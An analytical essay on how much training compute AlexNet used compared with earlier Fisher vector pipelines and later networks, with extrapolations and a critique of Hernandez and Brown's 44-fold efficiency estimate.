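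The budget of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP covers training one network, and training five took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Krizhevsky and colleagues don't give the number of epochs for pretraining. If it was again 90, each pretrained network took more than 12 times as much compute as an ordinary one, and the seven-network system took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It would then have used 30 times the compute of a single ordinary network for a gain of 2.8 points in top-5 accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu pair the single-network budget with a top-1 accuracy of about 63 percent. They also give AlexNet's performance as 36.7 percent, which is the top-1 error of the seven-network average, so they appear to have combined the compute of one network with the accuracy of seven.

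Hernandez and Brown's 79.1 percent is nearly four points below the 83.0 percent they list for the original AlexNet. Two differences in testing could explain more than half of the gap. Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over ten patches of each test image, which added 1.3 points on the 2010 images, whereas Hernandez and Brown used a single central patch. The 2010 images were also slightly easier for the original network than those of 2012. The compute needed to match AlexNet therefore depends on which accuracy is the target. Hernandez and Brown's network reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 epochs, so it used nearly a third of its training compute to gain the last 0.3 points.

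### AlexNet's budget beside the earlier ones

AlexNet, NEC-UIUC's system and the Xerox system have published results on the 2010 test images, so their accuracies are directly comparable. The compute figures for the two older systems are estimated from running times and an assumed processor speed of 1 to 5 GFLOP/s.

| System | Top-5 accuracy | Training compute (FLOP) | AlexNet's compute as a multiple |
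|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC, 2010 | 71.8% | 5 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.8 to 9 |
| Xerox, 2011 | 74.3% | 8 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ | 16 to 59 |
| AlexNet, one network | 83.0% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |

AlexNet's training compute was within about a factor of ten of NEC-UIUC's and may have been smaller. The gap to the more efficient Xerox system was larger. Dive into Deep Learning puts the peak speed of a quad-core CPU of AlexNet's time at about 200 GFLOP/s, and OpenAI assumes that CPUs achieve 17 percent of their peak, which would mean 8.5 GFLOP/s per core. At that speed, the Xerox system would have used about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tenth of AlexNet's total. The Xerox processors were probably slower, since the operations that can be counted imply little more than 1 GFLOP/s, so AlexNet's total is more likely to be near 50 times the Xerox system's than near 10 times.

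AlexNet used one or two orders of magnitude more computation than its predecessors, which is a substantial increase but far short of thousands of times more. Much of the growth in compute came after the switch to deep learning. OpenAI estimates that two later networks, VGG and a 150-layer ResNet, used 8.5 × 10¹⁸ and 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 20 times as much as AlexNet.

AlexNet used more compute than the Xerox system and was also more accurate, so the comparison cannot show which method needed less compute for the same accuracy. The compute-equivalent gain could be anything above about 1/59. It would be close to 1 if Fisher vectors could have reached 83 percent accuracy with 50 times the compute, and undefined if they could not have exceeded 78 percent with any amount of compute.

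These budgets cover only the final training run. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the constants for one layer type on a validation set, adjusted the learning rate by hand, and noted that they could not report test error rates for every model they tried. Each full trial at AlexNet's scale would have added 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 20 of them would have brought the total to nearly 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI also estimates about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a network in the same group's 2012 paper introducing dropout.

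The number of trials behind the pipelines is just as uncertain. Their developers could test a new classifier on features they had already extracted, which may have reduced the compute per trial, but they could also have tried many more combinations. Other researchers had developed hand-designed features such as SIFT through years of earlier experiments, and no one has estimated how much compute those experiments used.

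### What graphics processors changed

A GPU performs many simple operations at once, which suits convolution because the program can calculate each output independently of the others. According to Dive into Deep Learning, a GTX 580 had about eight times the peak speed of a contemporary quad-core CPU and nearly ten times the memory bandwidth. The GTX 580 sold for about $500 when it came out.

AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have taken between two and nine months on the Xerox group's 16-CPU server, at 1.2 to 5 GFLOP/s per CPU. They took less than a week on two GPUs. GPUs performed the same number of operations faster and more cheaply, which let a university group run a computation of this size. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that convolutional networks had until then been "prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images".

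Elapsed time barely changed between 2011 and 2012. The Xerox system took about a week on one server, and AlexNet took five to six days on one computer with two GPUs. AlexNet was nine points more accurate and needed no more machine-days, but it used at least ten times as many FLOP. A comparison in dollars would depend on how well the older pipelines could have run on GPUs, which the 2011 results do not show.

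The network also avoided the storage problem that had held back the pipelines. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton note in their contest slides, which have the same title as the paper, that the system needed only 27 GB of disk space to store the compressed photographs, against 2.8 TB for a set of uncompressed Fisher vectors. The network performs about 4.3 billion FLOP each time it trains on an image, and the image files average about 22 kilobytes, so it performs roughly 190,000 FLOP per byte. At that rate, the disk could easily supply data fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

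### A larger effort with a different network

Another neural network of the same period used far more hardware than AlexNet and performed worse. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with 1 billion weights that researchers at Google and Stanford trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. The training images were unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos.

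The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from its own internal features. Training adjusted the weights to make the reconstruction accurate, with a penalty that kept most features near zero. Some units came to respond to recognisable objects. The best unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, although the training images were not labelled as containing faces or not. Answering "no face" every time would have been 64.8 percent accurate.

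Le and colleagues then added a classifier and trained the whole network on labelled ImageNet photographs. It reached 19.2 percent top-1 accuracy on about 10,000 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet with one extra convolutional layer on nearly the same task and reached 32.6 percent. The best result they found from anyone else was 21.9 percent. The two groups split the images into training and test halves differently, but both thought such differences had little effect.

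Running 16,000 cores for three days equals 4.1 × 10⁹ core-seconds. At 1 to 5 GFLOP/s per core, the unlabelled stage alone took 4 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 9 to 44 times the compute used to train AlexNet for the contest. The fairer comparison is with the version of AlexNet that learned 10,000 categories. It had about 4.5 million training images, so 90 epochs would have taken about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, plus the compute for the extra layer. Le and colleagues also assigned some cores to reading and sending data. If only a third of the cores did arithmetic, the low end of the range falls to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the two networks could have used similar amounts of compute. Le and colleagues' network, which was less accurate, probably used more.

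The three days of unlabelled training raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, from the 16.1 percent the same network reached from random weights. The two designs differed in too many ways to tell from this comparison what caused AlexNet's advantage. For example, Le and colleagues' network learned separate weights for every position in the image, whereas AlexNet reused its kernels everywhere. The result shows that neural networks in 2012 did not all reach the same accuracy for a given amount of compute. Comparing this network, instead of AlexNet, with hand-engineered features would have given a very different result.

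### Comparison with the earlier trend in accuracy

AlexNet's lead looks large compared with the improvement in earlier years, but there is little earlier data to compare it with. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (AI Impacts, 2020) calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate the jump represented. AI Impacts was looking for technologies that had put a field more than ten years ahead of its trend, and AlexNet did not meet that threshold.

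The winning error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. The fall of 9.4 points in 2012 equals 3.9 years of progress at that rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead. A straight line is a doubtful model for an error rate, because reducing an error from 2 percent to 1 is much harder than reducing it from 50 percent to 49. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which gives 4 years, and with 1 divided by the error, which gives 6.

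With only two earlier contests, the estimated rate of progress before AlexNet depends on a single difference, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had made one more error per hundred images, for an error rate of 26.8 percent, the same method would put AlexNet about 6 years ahead on the raw error and nearly 12 years ahead on its reciprocal, which is over the ten-year threshold. With one fewer error per hundred, the figures would be about 1.5 and 3 years. The change of labels between those two contests could have altered the winning error by roughly that much.

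The 2012 runner-up's result gives further reason to doubt the earlier rate of progress. Its error of 26.2 percent was slightly higher than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the contest would have recorded no improvement that year. This might mean that Fisher vectors were approaching a plateau, or only that the new dog breeds made the 2012 images harder and none of AlexNet's competitors was as strong as the best team of 2011.

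## Experiments that scale up or extend the older methods

AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on the 2010 test images was 83.0 percent, 8.7 points above the best Fisher vector system of 2011. The compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute Fisher vectors would have needed to close that gap, and possibly no amount would have been enough. In experiments that bear on this question, researchers either enlarged the old pipeline or added new parts to it, often trainable ones.

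### Adding Gaussians to the Fisher vector

A year before AlexNet, Sánchez and Perronnin ran the most direct test. They varied the number of Gaussians in the model of typical patches, which sets the length of the Fisher vector. They kept everything else the same: SIFT descriptors, about 1,000 patches per image, no division into regions, and linear SVMs. Increasing the number of Gaussians from 16 to 256 lengthened the vector from 2,048 to 32,768 numbers and raised top-5 accuracy on the 1,000 labels from 32.7 to 46.2 percent.

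On groups of only 10 labels, the same change raised accuracy from 97.5 to 98.2 percent. There was little room to improve because the test allowed five guesses among ten labels. Longer vectors are worth the extra compute only on tasks hard enough for them to make a larger difference.

Longer training helped much less. The SVMs normally went through 50 rounds, and ten times as many added only 1 to 2 points.

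The table lists the group's results with an original estimate of compute. The estimate includes 4 FLOP for each number the program compares with a Gaussian and 4 FLOP for each feature in each SVM step. It omits the compute for the SIFT and colour descriptors, which does not depend on the number of Gaussians, so the totals are too low, especially the first.

| System | Numbers per image | Compute (FLOP) | Top-5 accuracy |
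|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Gaussians, 1,000 patches | 2,048 | 6 × 10¹² | 32.7% |
| 256 Gaussians | 32,768 | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.2% |
| 256 Gaussians, 8 regions | 262,144 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 56.1% |
| 1,024 Gaussians, 4 regions, 10,000 patches, 200 rounds | 524,288 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 67.9% |
| The same, plus a second system for colour | 1,048,576 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 74.3% |

Dividing the image into regions roughly doubled the compute and raised accuracy by 9.9 points. Training the SVM for ten times as many rounds on the undivided image would have multiplied the compute by 2.5 and raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Anyone who scaled up only the training rounds would have concluded that Fisher vectors plateaued below 50 percent accuracy.

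Over the whole table, accuracy rises by about 4 points per doubling of compute, with no sign of slowing. But the later gains came from changing several things at once, and some of these changes, such as adding colour, can be made only once.

### Extrapolating to AlexNet's accuracy

In the simplest extrapolation, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the vector's length. Going from 16 to 256 Gaussians, which is four doublings, added 13.5 points, or 3.4 per doubling. At that rate, going from 46.2 to 83.0 percent would take another 10.9 doublings, or 1,900 times as many Gaussians. Each image would then need about 490,000 Gaussians and 63 million numbers. The counted compute would grow in proportion, to about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so its compute-equivalent gain would be 0.4, meaning the old method would have needed less compute.

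This extrapolation is hard to believe. The program took about 1,000 patches from each image, so nearly all of the 490,000 Gaussians would have no patch to describe. More Gaussians could help only if the program also took more patches, and the compute would then grow with the number of Gaussians times the number of patches. The line would also pass 100 percent after five more doublings.

A second set of results suggests that accuracy levels off as vectors get longer. Sánchez and Perronnin shortened their 32,768-number vectors by hashing, which adds together randomly chosen groups of numbers. Vectors of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 numbers reached 29.0, 35.6, 40.4 and 43.8 percent accuracy, and the full vector reached 46.2 percent. The successive doublings added 6.6, 4.8, 3.4 and 2.4 points, each gain about 0.71 times the one before. If this pattern continued indefinitely, further doublings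 would add a total of 5.9 points, and accuracy would level off at about 52 percent. Longer vectors would then never match AlexNet's accuracy, however much compute they used, so AlexNet's gain in compute efficiency would be infinite.

The same group passed that plateau by adding regions, so it is not a limit on Fisher vectors in general. Hashing also discards information, so a hashed vector is an imperfect substitute for one with fewer Gaussians. A 2,048-number vector built with fewer Gaussians scored 32.7 percent, while one hashed to that size scored 29.0 percent.

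A fairer extrapolation starts from the best system, at 74.3 percent. Suppose that the next doubling of compute adds 2.4r points, the one after it 2.4r², and so on, where r is the ratio between successive gains. The plateau is then

74.3 + 2.4r / (1 − r)

and the number of doublings, n, needed to match AlexNet is the solution of

2.4r(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) = 8.7

| Ratio r | Plateau | Compute needed for 83.0% (FLOP) | AlexNet's compute-equivalent gain |
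|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | None | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 95.9% | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 |
| 0.85 | 87.9% | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 83.9% | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 29 |
| 0.79 | 83.3% | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 300 |
| 0.78 | 82.8% | No amount | Infinite |
| 0.71 | 80.2% | No amount | Infinite |

The gain rises from 29 to infinity as r falls from 0.80 to 0.78, and the 2011 experiments don't determine r that precisely. The value of 0.71 comes from four differences between hashed vectors, and there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio in a system with colour, regions and ten times as many patches. On this evidence, a plateau below AlexNet's accuracy is plausible, but so is a finite gain of almost any size.

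### Fisher vectors in more than one layer

An ordinary Fisher vector pools all the patches of an image in one step, so it cannot record how small patterns combine into larger ones. *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) tested whether a second layer would help.

Their program computes a Fisher vector for each of thousands of small overlapping windows in an image. Each vector would have about 82,000 numbers, too many to store for every window, so the program reduces it to the scores of 1,000 linear SVMs, one per label. By assigning each patch in a window to a single Gaussian, it can calculate these scores without writing out the full vector. It then joins the scores of neighbouring windows in two-by-two blocks, compresses each block to 256 numbers, and computes a second Fisher vector from these over the whole image. The final classifiers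 use whole-image Fisher vectors from both layers.

On the 2010 test images, the Fisher network's first layer alone reached 76.4 percent top-5 accuracy, the second 77.7, and the two together 79.2. Simonyan and colleagues did not average predictions over several versions of each test image. Without that averaging, AlexNet reached 81.7 percent, so the fairest comparison puts AlexNet 2.5 points ahead. AlexNet also had the advantage of training on shifted and mirrored images, which the Fisher network did not use.

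The first layer on its own is an ordinary Fisher vector pipeline, so its result bears on whether shallow methods had reached a plateau. It beat the 2011 Xerox system by two points with vectors less than a sixth as long. It added each patch's position to the patch's descriptor instead of dividing the image into regions. Two years of design work had therefore improved the best shallow result only slightly, which is consistent with a flattening curve. This evidence is only indirect, because the improvement did not come from more compute.

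Training on SIFT descriptors took about a day on 200 processor cores. At the 1 to 5 GFLOP/s per core assumed for the earlier pipelines, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the colour half took as long, the whole system used 3.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or between 7 and 37 percent of AlexNet's training compute. The researchers describe their method as less demanding to train than a convolutional network.

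Whether this still counts as a hand-engineered pipeline is debatable. It uses the usual descriptors, and a reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published the work, called the design "predominantly hand-designed", with relatively few learned parameters. However, the image labels now shape the features between the layers as well as the final classifier, and the researchers took the idea of stacking layers from deep networks.

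Multiplying the Fisher network's label probabilities by those of the researchers' own copy of AlexNet raised accuracy from 83.2 percent for the copy alone to 85.6 percent. The hand-designed features evidently contained some information that the trained network lacked.

*Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks* (Perronnin and Larlus, 2015) kept the Fisher vector as the first stage but replaced the SVMs with several fully connected layers trained by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train AlexNet. This hybrid clearly outperformed standard Fisher vector systems. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) lists its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as 78.4 percent.

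### Giving Fisher vectors the networks' training methods

Part of AlexNet's lead might have come from techniques that the older pipelines could adopt just as easily. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues tested this in *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 labels. They used the same type of final classifier for Fisher vectors and convolutional networks, and the same data augmentation, which consisted of five crops of each image and their mirror images.

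| Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Fisher vector, 256 Gaussians | 64.4% |
| Fisher vector, 512 Gaussians | 65.4% |
| Fisher vector, 512 Gaussians, with augmentation | 68.0% |
| Medium-sized network | 77.0% |
| Medium-sized network, with augmentation | 79.9% |

Augmentation helped both methods by about 3 points, so it explains almost none of the gap between them. Doubling the number of Gaussians added 1 point. Colour descriptors added another point, but only without augmentation. One would expect such small, shrinking gains near a plateau, although accuracy may plateau sooner on a benchmark with about 5,000 training images than on ImageNet.

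The comparison does not control for training data or compute. Chatfield and colleagues had first trained the networks on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vector pipeline learned only from the much smaller benchmark. Training on ImageNet took between 5 days and 3 weeks on one GPU. Once trained, a medium-sized network produced its features about 50 times faster than the best Fisher vector program on a single core. A researcher who already had a trained network would therefore get higher accuracy with less compute, but one who had to train it would also need the days or weeks of GPU time.

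### Fixed filters and dictionaries of patches

Scattering transforms allow a cleaner test of what learning contributes. A scattering transform filters an image with wavelets, small wave patterns at several sizes and angles. It then takes the absolute values of the results, applies a second set of wavelets, and averages over small areas. It resembles a convolutional network whose filters are designed mathematically instead of learned. Zarka and colleagues put different learned stages on top of these fixed features and measured accuracy on the 2012 validation images.

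| System | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Scattering, fully connected layers as in AlexNet | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Scattering, learned dictionary, linear classifier | 51.6% | 73.7% |
| Scattering, learned dictionary, fully connected layers | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an extra learned matrix | 62.8% | 83.7% |
| AlexNet, later reimplementation | 56.5% | 79.1% |

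The dictionary, D, is a set of 2,048 patterns. At each of 196 positions in the image, the program describes the scattering features β as a combination of a few patterns, with weights α that cannot be negative. It chooses the weights to

minimise ½‖β − Dα‖² + λ × (sum of the weights in α)

where a larger λ leaves fewer weights above zero. In the trained system only about 4 percent were. To find them, the program starts with α at zero and repeats the step

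α ← max(0, α + Dᵀ(β − Dα) − λₙ)

The algorithm repeats this step 12 times, lowering the threshold λₙ each time. Each step applies max(0, x), the function AlexNet uses in its units, so the steps amount to a 12-layer network whose layers share their weights. Training adjusts D by passing errors back through all 12 layers.

Accuracy rises by 39 points from the first row, where the program learns very little, to the last, where it learns a great deal. A system with hand-designed filters could therefore match AlexNet, but only with several million learned weights between the filters and the classifier, so it no longer belongs with the hand-engineered pipelines.

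Matching AlexNet in this way probably took more compute than AlexNet itself. Zarka and colleagues do not report how much compute they used, but the published dimensions imply about 3 billion multiply-adds per image for the dictionary steps and the compression before them, against 711 million for the whole of AlexNet. Over 160 epochs this comes to about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than seven times AlexNet's total. The researchers wanted a network they could analyse mathematically and did not try to minimise compute, so others could probably reach the same accuracy with less.

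Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, stayed closer to the old approach. Their program builds its dictionary from random patches of the training images, which it whitens to remove the correlations between neighbouring pixels. It then describes every patch of each image by listing the closest dictionary patches, averages these lists over areas of the image, and trains a linear classifier on the result. Only this last step uses the labels.

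On CIFAR-10, the benchmark of very small images with 10 labels, this method reached 85.6 percent accuracy with 10,000 dictionary patches and 86.7 percent with 60,000. Adding a hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, close to the 89.1 percent that Thiry and colleagues list for AlexNet. When they replaced the patches with random noise, accuracy fell by about 8 points, which shows that statistics from real images help even though the features are not trained for the task.

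Thiry and colleagues also ran the method on ImageNet and report that it exceeded all existing methods without learned representations. The earlier results they cite for such methods are low, with about 45 percent top-5 accuracy for scattering and 20 percent top-1 accuracy for networks with random weights. Beating these results does not show that patches can beat Fisher vectors, let alone AlexNet, and a method that comes within a point of AlexNet on 10 labels can still be far behind it on 1,000.

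BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, also describe an image by its patches, but they learn those descriptions. Thiry and colleagues list them among the patch encoders that are competitive on ImageNet and note that these encoders rely on many successive layers. BagNets are therefore evidence that an accurate system can work from local patches, but not that hand-engineered descriptions of those patches would have been enough.

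| Method | What the labels train | Hand-engineered? |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow Fisher vector | Final linear classifier | Yes |
| Dictionary of image patches, linear classifier | Final linear classifier | Yes |
| Deep Fisher network | Compression between layers and final classifier | Mostly |
| Fisher vector with fully connected layers | Several layers after the Fisher vector | Partly |
| Scattering with learned dictionary | Dictionary, compression and fully connected layers | Only the first stage |
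| BagNets | The patch features and the classifier | No |

The shallow Fisher vector has the best top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of the fully hand-engineered systems, at 76.4 percent. All the systems here that came closer to AlexNet used the labels to train at least one stage before the final classifier.

### The argument that a first success hides a larger gain

Hernandez and Brown began their measurements with AlexNet and found that matching it took 44 times less compute by 2019. They think this may strongly underestimate progress in image classification, because it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. They suggest that the first system to achieve something new may represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more.

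They ask how much compute it would have taken to reach the same performance by scaling up earlier systems, with more parameters, enough data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". In their example, Go, simply enlarging DQN, an early game-playing network, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals. Further back, many problems could only be solved by searching through every possibility, and the gain over that is astronomical. Once a better method exists, researchers rerun it and its successors, so they never measure how much compute the older method would have needed.

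A measurement that starts with AlexNet can't detect an improvement that AlexNet had already made, so the reasoning is sound to that extent. But the figure of 100 is a judgement that Hernandez and Brown do not derive from any experiment on image recognition. They say they left this part of progress unquantified because it is less tractable. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but rejected the question because no one could observe the answer.

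The comparison with exhaustive search, a naive method, may also greatly overstate AlexNet's gain over its actual rivals in 2012, which were Fisher vector systems refined over years. In the extrapolations from the Xerox system, the gain is 100 only if the ratio r is between 0.79 and 0.80. A slightly higher ratio gives a gain below 30, and a slightly lower one gives an infinite gain. The data are compatible with a gain of 100 but do not favour it over 1 or infinity.

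The deep Fisher network came within a few points of AlexNet's accuracy with less compute, which is some evidence against a large hidden gain at accuracies slightly below AlexNet's. This evidence is not conclusive, because the network was designed after AlexNet and borrowed from it, and because stacking layers changes the older method as well as scaling it up. If the hidden gain is 100-fold or more, most of it must arise in the last few points below AlexNet's accuracy or depend on ideas that the older pipelines later took from neural networks.

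### Reporting a gain when there may be a plateau

If the old method never reaches the new one's accuracy, researchers can still report a lower bound on the gain. They divide the most compute anyone has tried with the old method by the new method's compute.

Hernandez and Brown discuss a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems that worked in a similar way. When a program had not solved a problem after 30,000 seconds, the benchmark recorded its time as 30,000 seconds. Early programs probably reached this limit more often, which made them look faster than they were, so the measured speedup was an underestimate.

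For Fisher vectors, the bounds on the gain are weak. The Xerox system gives a bound of at most 1/16, and the deep Fisher network gives one of at most about 0.4. To establish a gain of at least 100, someone would have to train a well-designed Fisher vector system with 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and find that it still fell short of 83 percent. A processor sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could do that much arithmetic in five and a half days. Tuning an abandoned method at a scale it wasn't designed for is now a bigger obstacle than the compute.

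Another option is to measure the gain at a lower accuracy that both methods reach. The deep Fisher network reached 79.2 percent with an estimated 3.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 epochs, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlexNet's compute-equivalent gain at about 79 percent would then be between 0.1 and 0.5, meaning AlexNet needed two to nine times as much compute as the deep Fisher network.

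That range depends on assumed processor speeds and on two different sets of test images. The experiment may also overstate the compute AlexNet needed, because it cut the step size abruptly every 30 epochs. For other networks, Hernandez and Brown found that a smoother schedule often reduced the compute needed to reach this accuracy by a factor of 2 to 4. A smaller network designed for 79 percent might have needed even less. The result casts doubt on whether AlexNet was more efficient at this accuracy, but doesn't show that it was less efficient. It also doesn't extend to 83 percent, which the pipeline might not reach with any amount of compute.

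Hernandez and Brown recommend showing the whole curve when a single ratio would be astronomical or meaningless. In their own curves for networks, for example, VGG-11, a successor to AlexNet, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that both attained, but achieved a higher final accuracy. A ratio taken at AlexNet's accuracy would show only the extra compute.

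## Retraining later networks to a fixed accuracy

To measure how much compute a later neural network needs to match AlexNet's accuracy, researchers train it until it reaches that accuracy and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown did this for 15 networks that followed AlexNet, the newest from 2019. Researchers can only extrapolate how much compute Fisher vectors would have needed.

### The 44-fold reduction

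In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown mostly used open-source versions of the networks with their default settings, and planned to train each for 90 epochs. The AlexNet they trained finished with a top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent, which became the target for the other networks. They recorded how many epochs each network took to reach the target and ignored the rest of the run. To calculate the training compute, they multiplied the FLOP per image for a forward pass by the number of images per epoch, the number of epochs, and the usual factor of 3 to include the backward pass.

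AlexNet needed 3 × (0.77 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) × 90, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient of the later networks, needed 3 × (0.39 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) × 4, or 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, 44 times less. These figures probably count each multiply-add as one operation, so the true totals are about twice as high, but the ratio is the same.

The table lists AlexNet and the five networks that set a new record. The two columns before the final one show how much of each gain came from fewer epochs and how much came from less arithmetic per epoch.

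| Network | Date | Epochs | FLOP per image (billions) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
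| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A 44-fold reduction is log₂(44), or 5.46, halvings. Over seven years,

halving time = 84 months / 5.46 = 15.4 months

which is close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown give. They estimate that hardware became 11 times more efficient over the same period, following Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor density every two years. Multiplying the two gains makes AlexNet's accuracy nearly 500 times cheaper to reach in 2019 than in 2012.

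Progress was much less steady than the average suggests. No network set a record between September 2014 and April 2017, although the influential ResNets came out in that time. The record gain then rose from 4.3 to 21 within about three months. Most networks fell far short of the record. The median gain of the 15 later networks was only 3.6, and two of them, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet.

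### Possible causes of the gain

Hernandez and Brown credit five improvements. Sparsity means each unit takes input from only some of the units before it, which reduces the arithmetic. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs so that their average and spread stay steady during training. Residual connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Better scaling means choosing a suitable depth, width and image resolution for the target accuracy. In architecture search, a program tries many designs and keeps the best.

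The evidence for each comes from a different comparison:

| Improvement | Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | GoogLeNet compared with AlexNet | 4.3 |
| Batch normalisation | Its inventors' own test, at the accuracy of a later network, Inception | 14 |
| Scaling | A ResNet-50 shrunk to suit AlexNet's accuracy | 2.1 |
| Architecture search | EfficientNet-b0 compared with ShuffleNet v2 | 1.8 |
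| Residual connections | ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both have them | Not measured |

If these gains were independent, their product would be about 230, five times the total they are supposed to explain. Some of them must therefore overlap, or be smaller at AlexNet's accuracy than in the original tests. It is also doubtful that sparsity deserves credit. GoogLeNet needs 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, so its whole gain came from training for fewer epochs. Sparsity could have helped only indirectly, by making practical a larger network that needed fewer epochs.

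A proper test would remove one improvement at a time from a successful network while holding its size constant. Hernandez and Brown tried a few such removals, but they relied mainly on what each network's inventors credited for its gains, and they point out that inventors have an incentive to emphasise whatever is new. When they removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, the network did not learn at all. They suspect it would have needed more careful starting weights, so the result doesn't show how much batch normalisation contributed.

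### How far the 44 depends on the procedure

If the AlexNet run had ended after 62 epochs, at 78.8 percent accuracy, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. The halving time would have been about 17 months.

The learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size shrinks during training, has a larger effect. The usual schedule cut the step size tenfold every 30 epochs, and many networks trained with it reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown then switched every network except AlexNet to a smooth schedule, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

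The paper doesn't list which networks needed 31 epochs. If GoogLeNet was one of them, its gain under the old schedule would have been 1.1, so nearly all of the progress up to 2014 would have come from the schedule. For ShuffleNet v2, the gain would have been 16 instead of 25. A smooth schedule does improve training, but researchers could have applied it to AlexNet too. AlexNet might then have reached 79 percent in a shorter run, which would lower all the gains in the table.

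EfficientNet-b0's result is also sensitive to small changes in the epoch count, which was only four. If the network crossed the target just after the third epoch, the gain was nearly 59-fold. The four-epoch figure came from EfficientNet's own developers, who shortened the warm-up, a period of small steps at the start of training, from five epochs to one for this test. If the longer warm-up had added four epochs, the gain would have been 22-fold.

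A gain of 44 may also be too low. AlexNet was the only network with settings tuned for this accuracy, and the copy of it probably started from better initial weights than the original, which would have made it learn faster. A gain between 20 and 60 fits these considerations, and even a gain of 20 is a large reduction in compute.

These figures exclude the compute used to find the better designs. The omission matters most for EfficientNet-b0, because architecture search involves training many candidates. Suppose the search used as much compute as 1,000 of EfficientNet-b0's short runs, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Each later run saves 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP compared with ShuffleNet v2, so people would have to train about 1,250 networks to save as much compute as the search used. A popular design easily reaches that number, but a group that ran the search and trained only one network would have used far more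 compute than AlexNet's final run did. Other improvements probably reduced the compute needed for development, since they let networks train well under a wider range of settings. Hernandez and Brown did not measure either effect.

### Networks with higher final accuracy

VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy both networks reached. It took 12 epochs to match AlexNet's final accuracy of about 79 percent, which, at 8 billion FLOP per image, came to 1.4 times AlexNet's training compute. With further training, VGG-11 reached 86.8 percent.

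A later network can therefore need more compute to reach low accuracies and still be worth having, which is consistent with the upward hypothesis. But networks with higher accuracy did not always have this disadvantage. GoogLeNet outperformed AlexNet at every amount of compute, as ResNet-50 did VGG-11.

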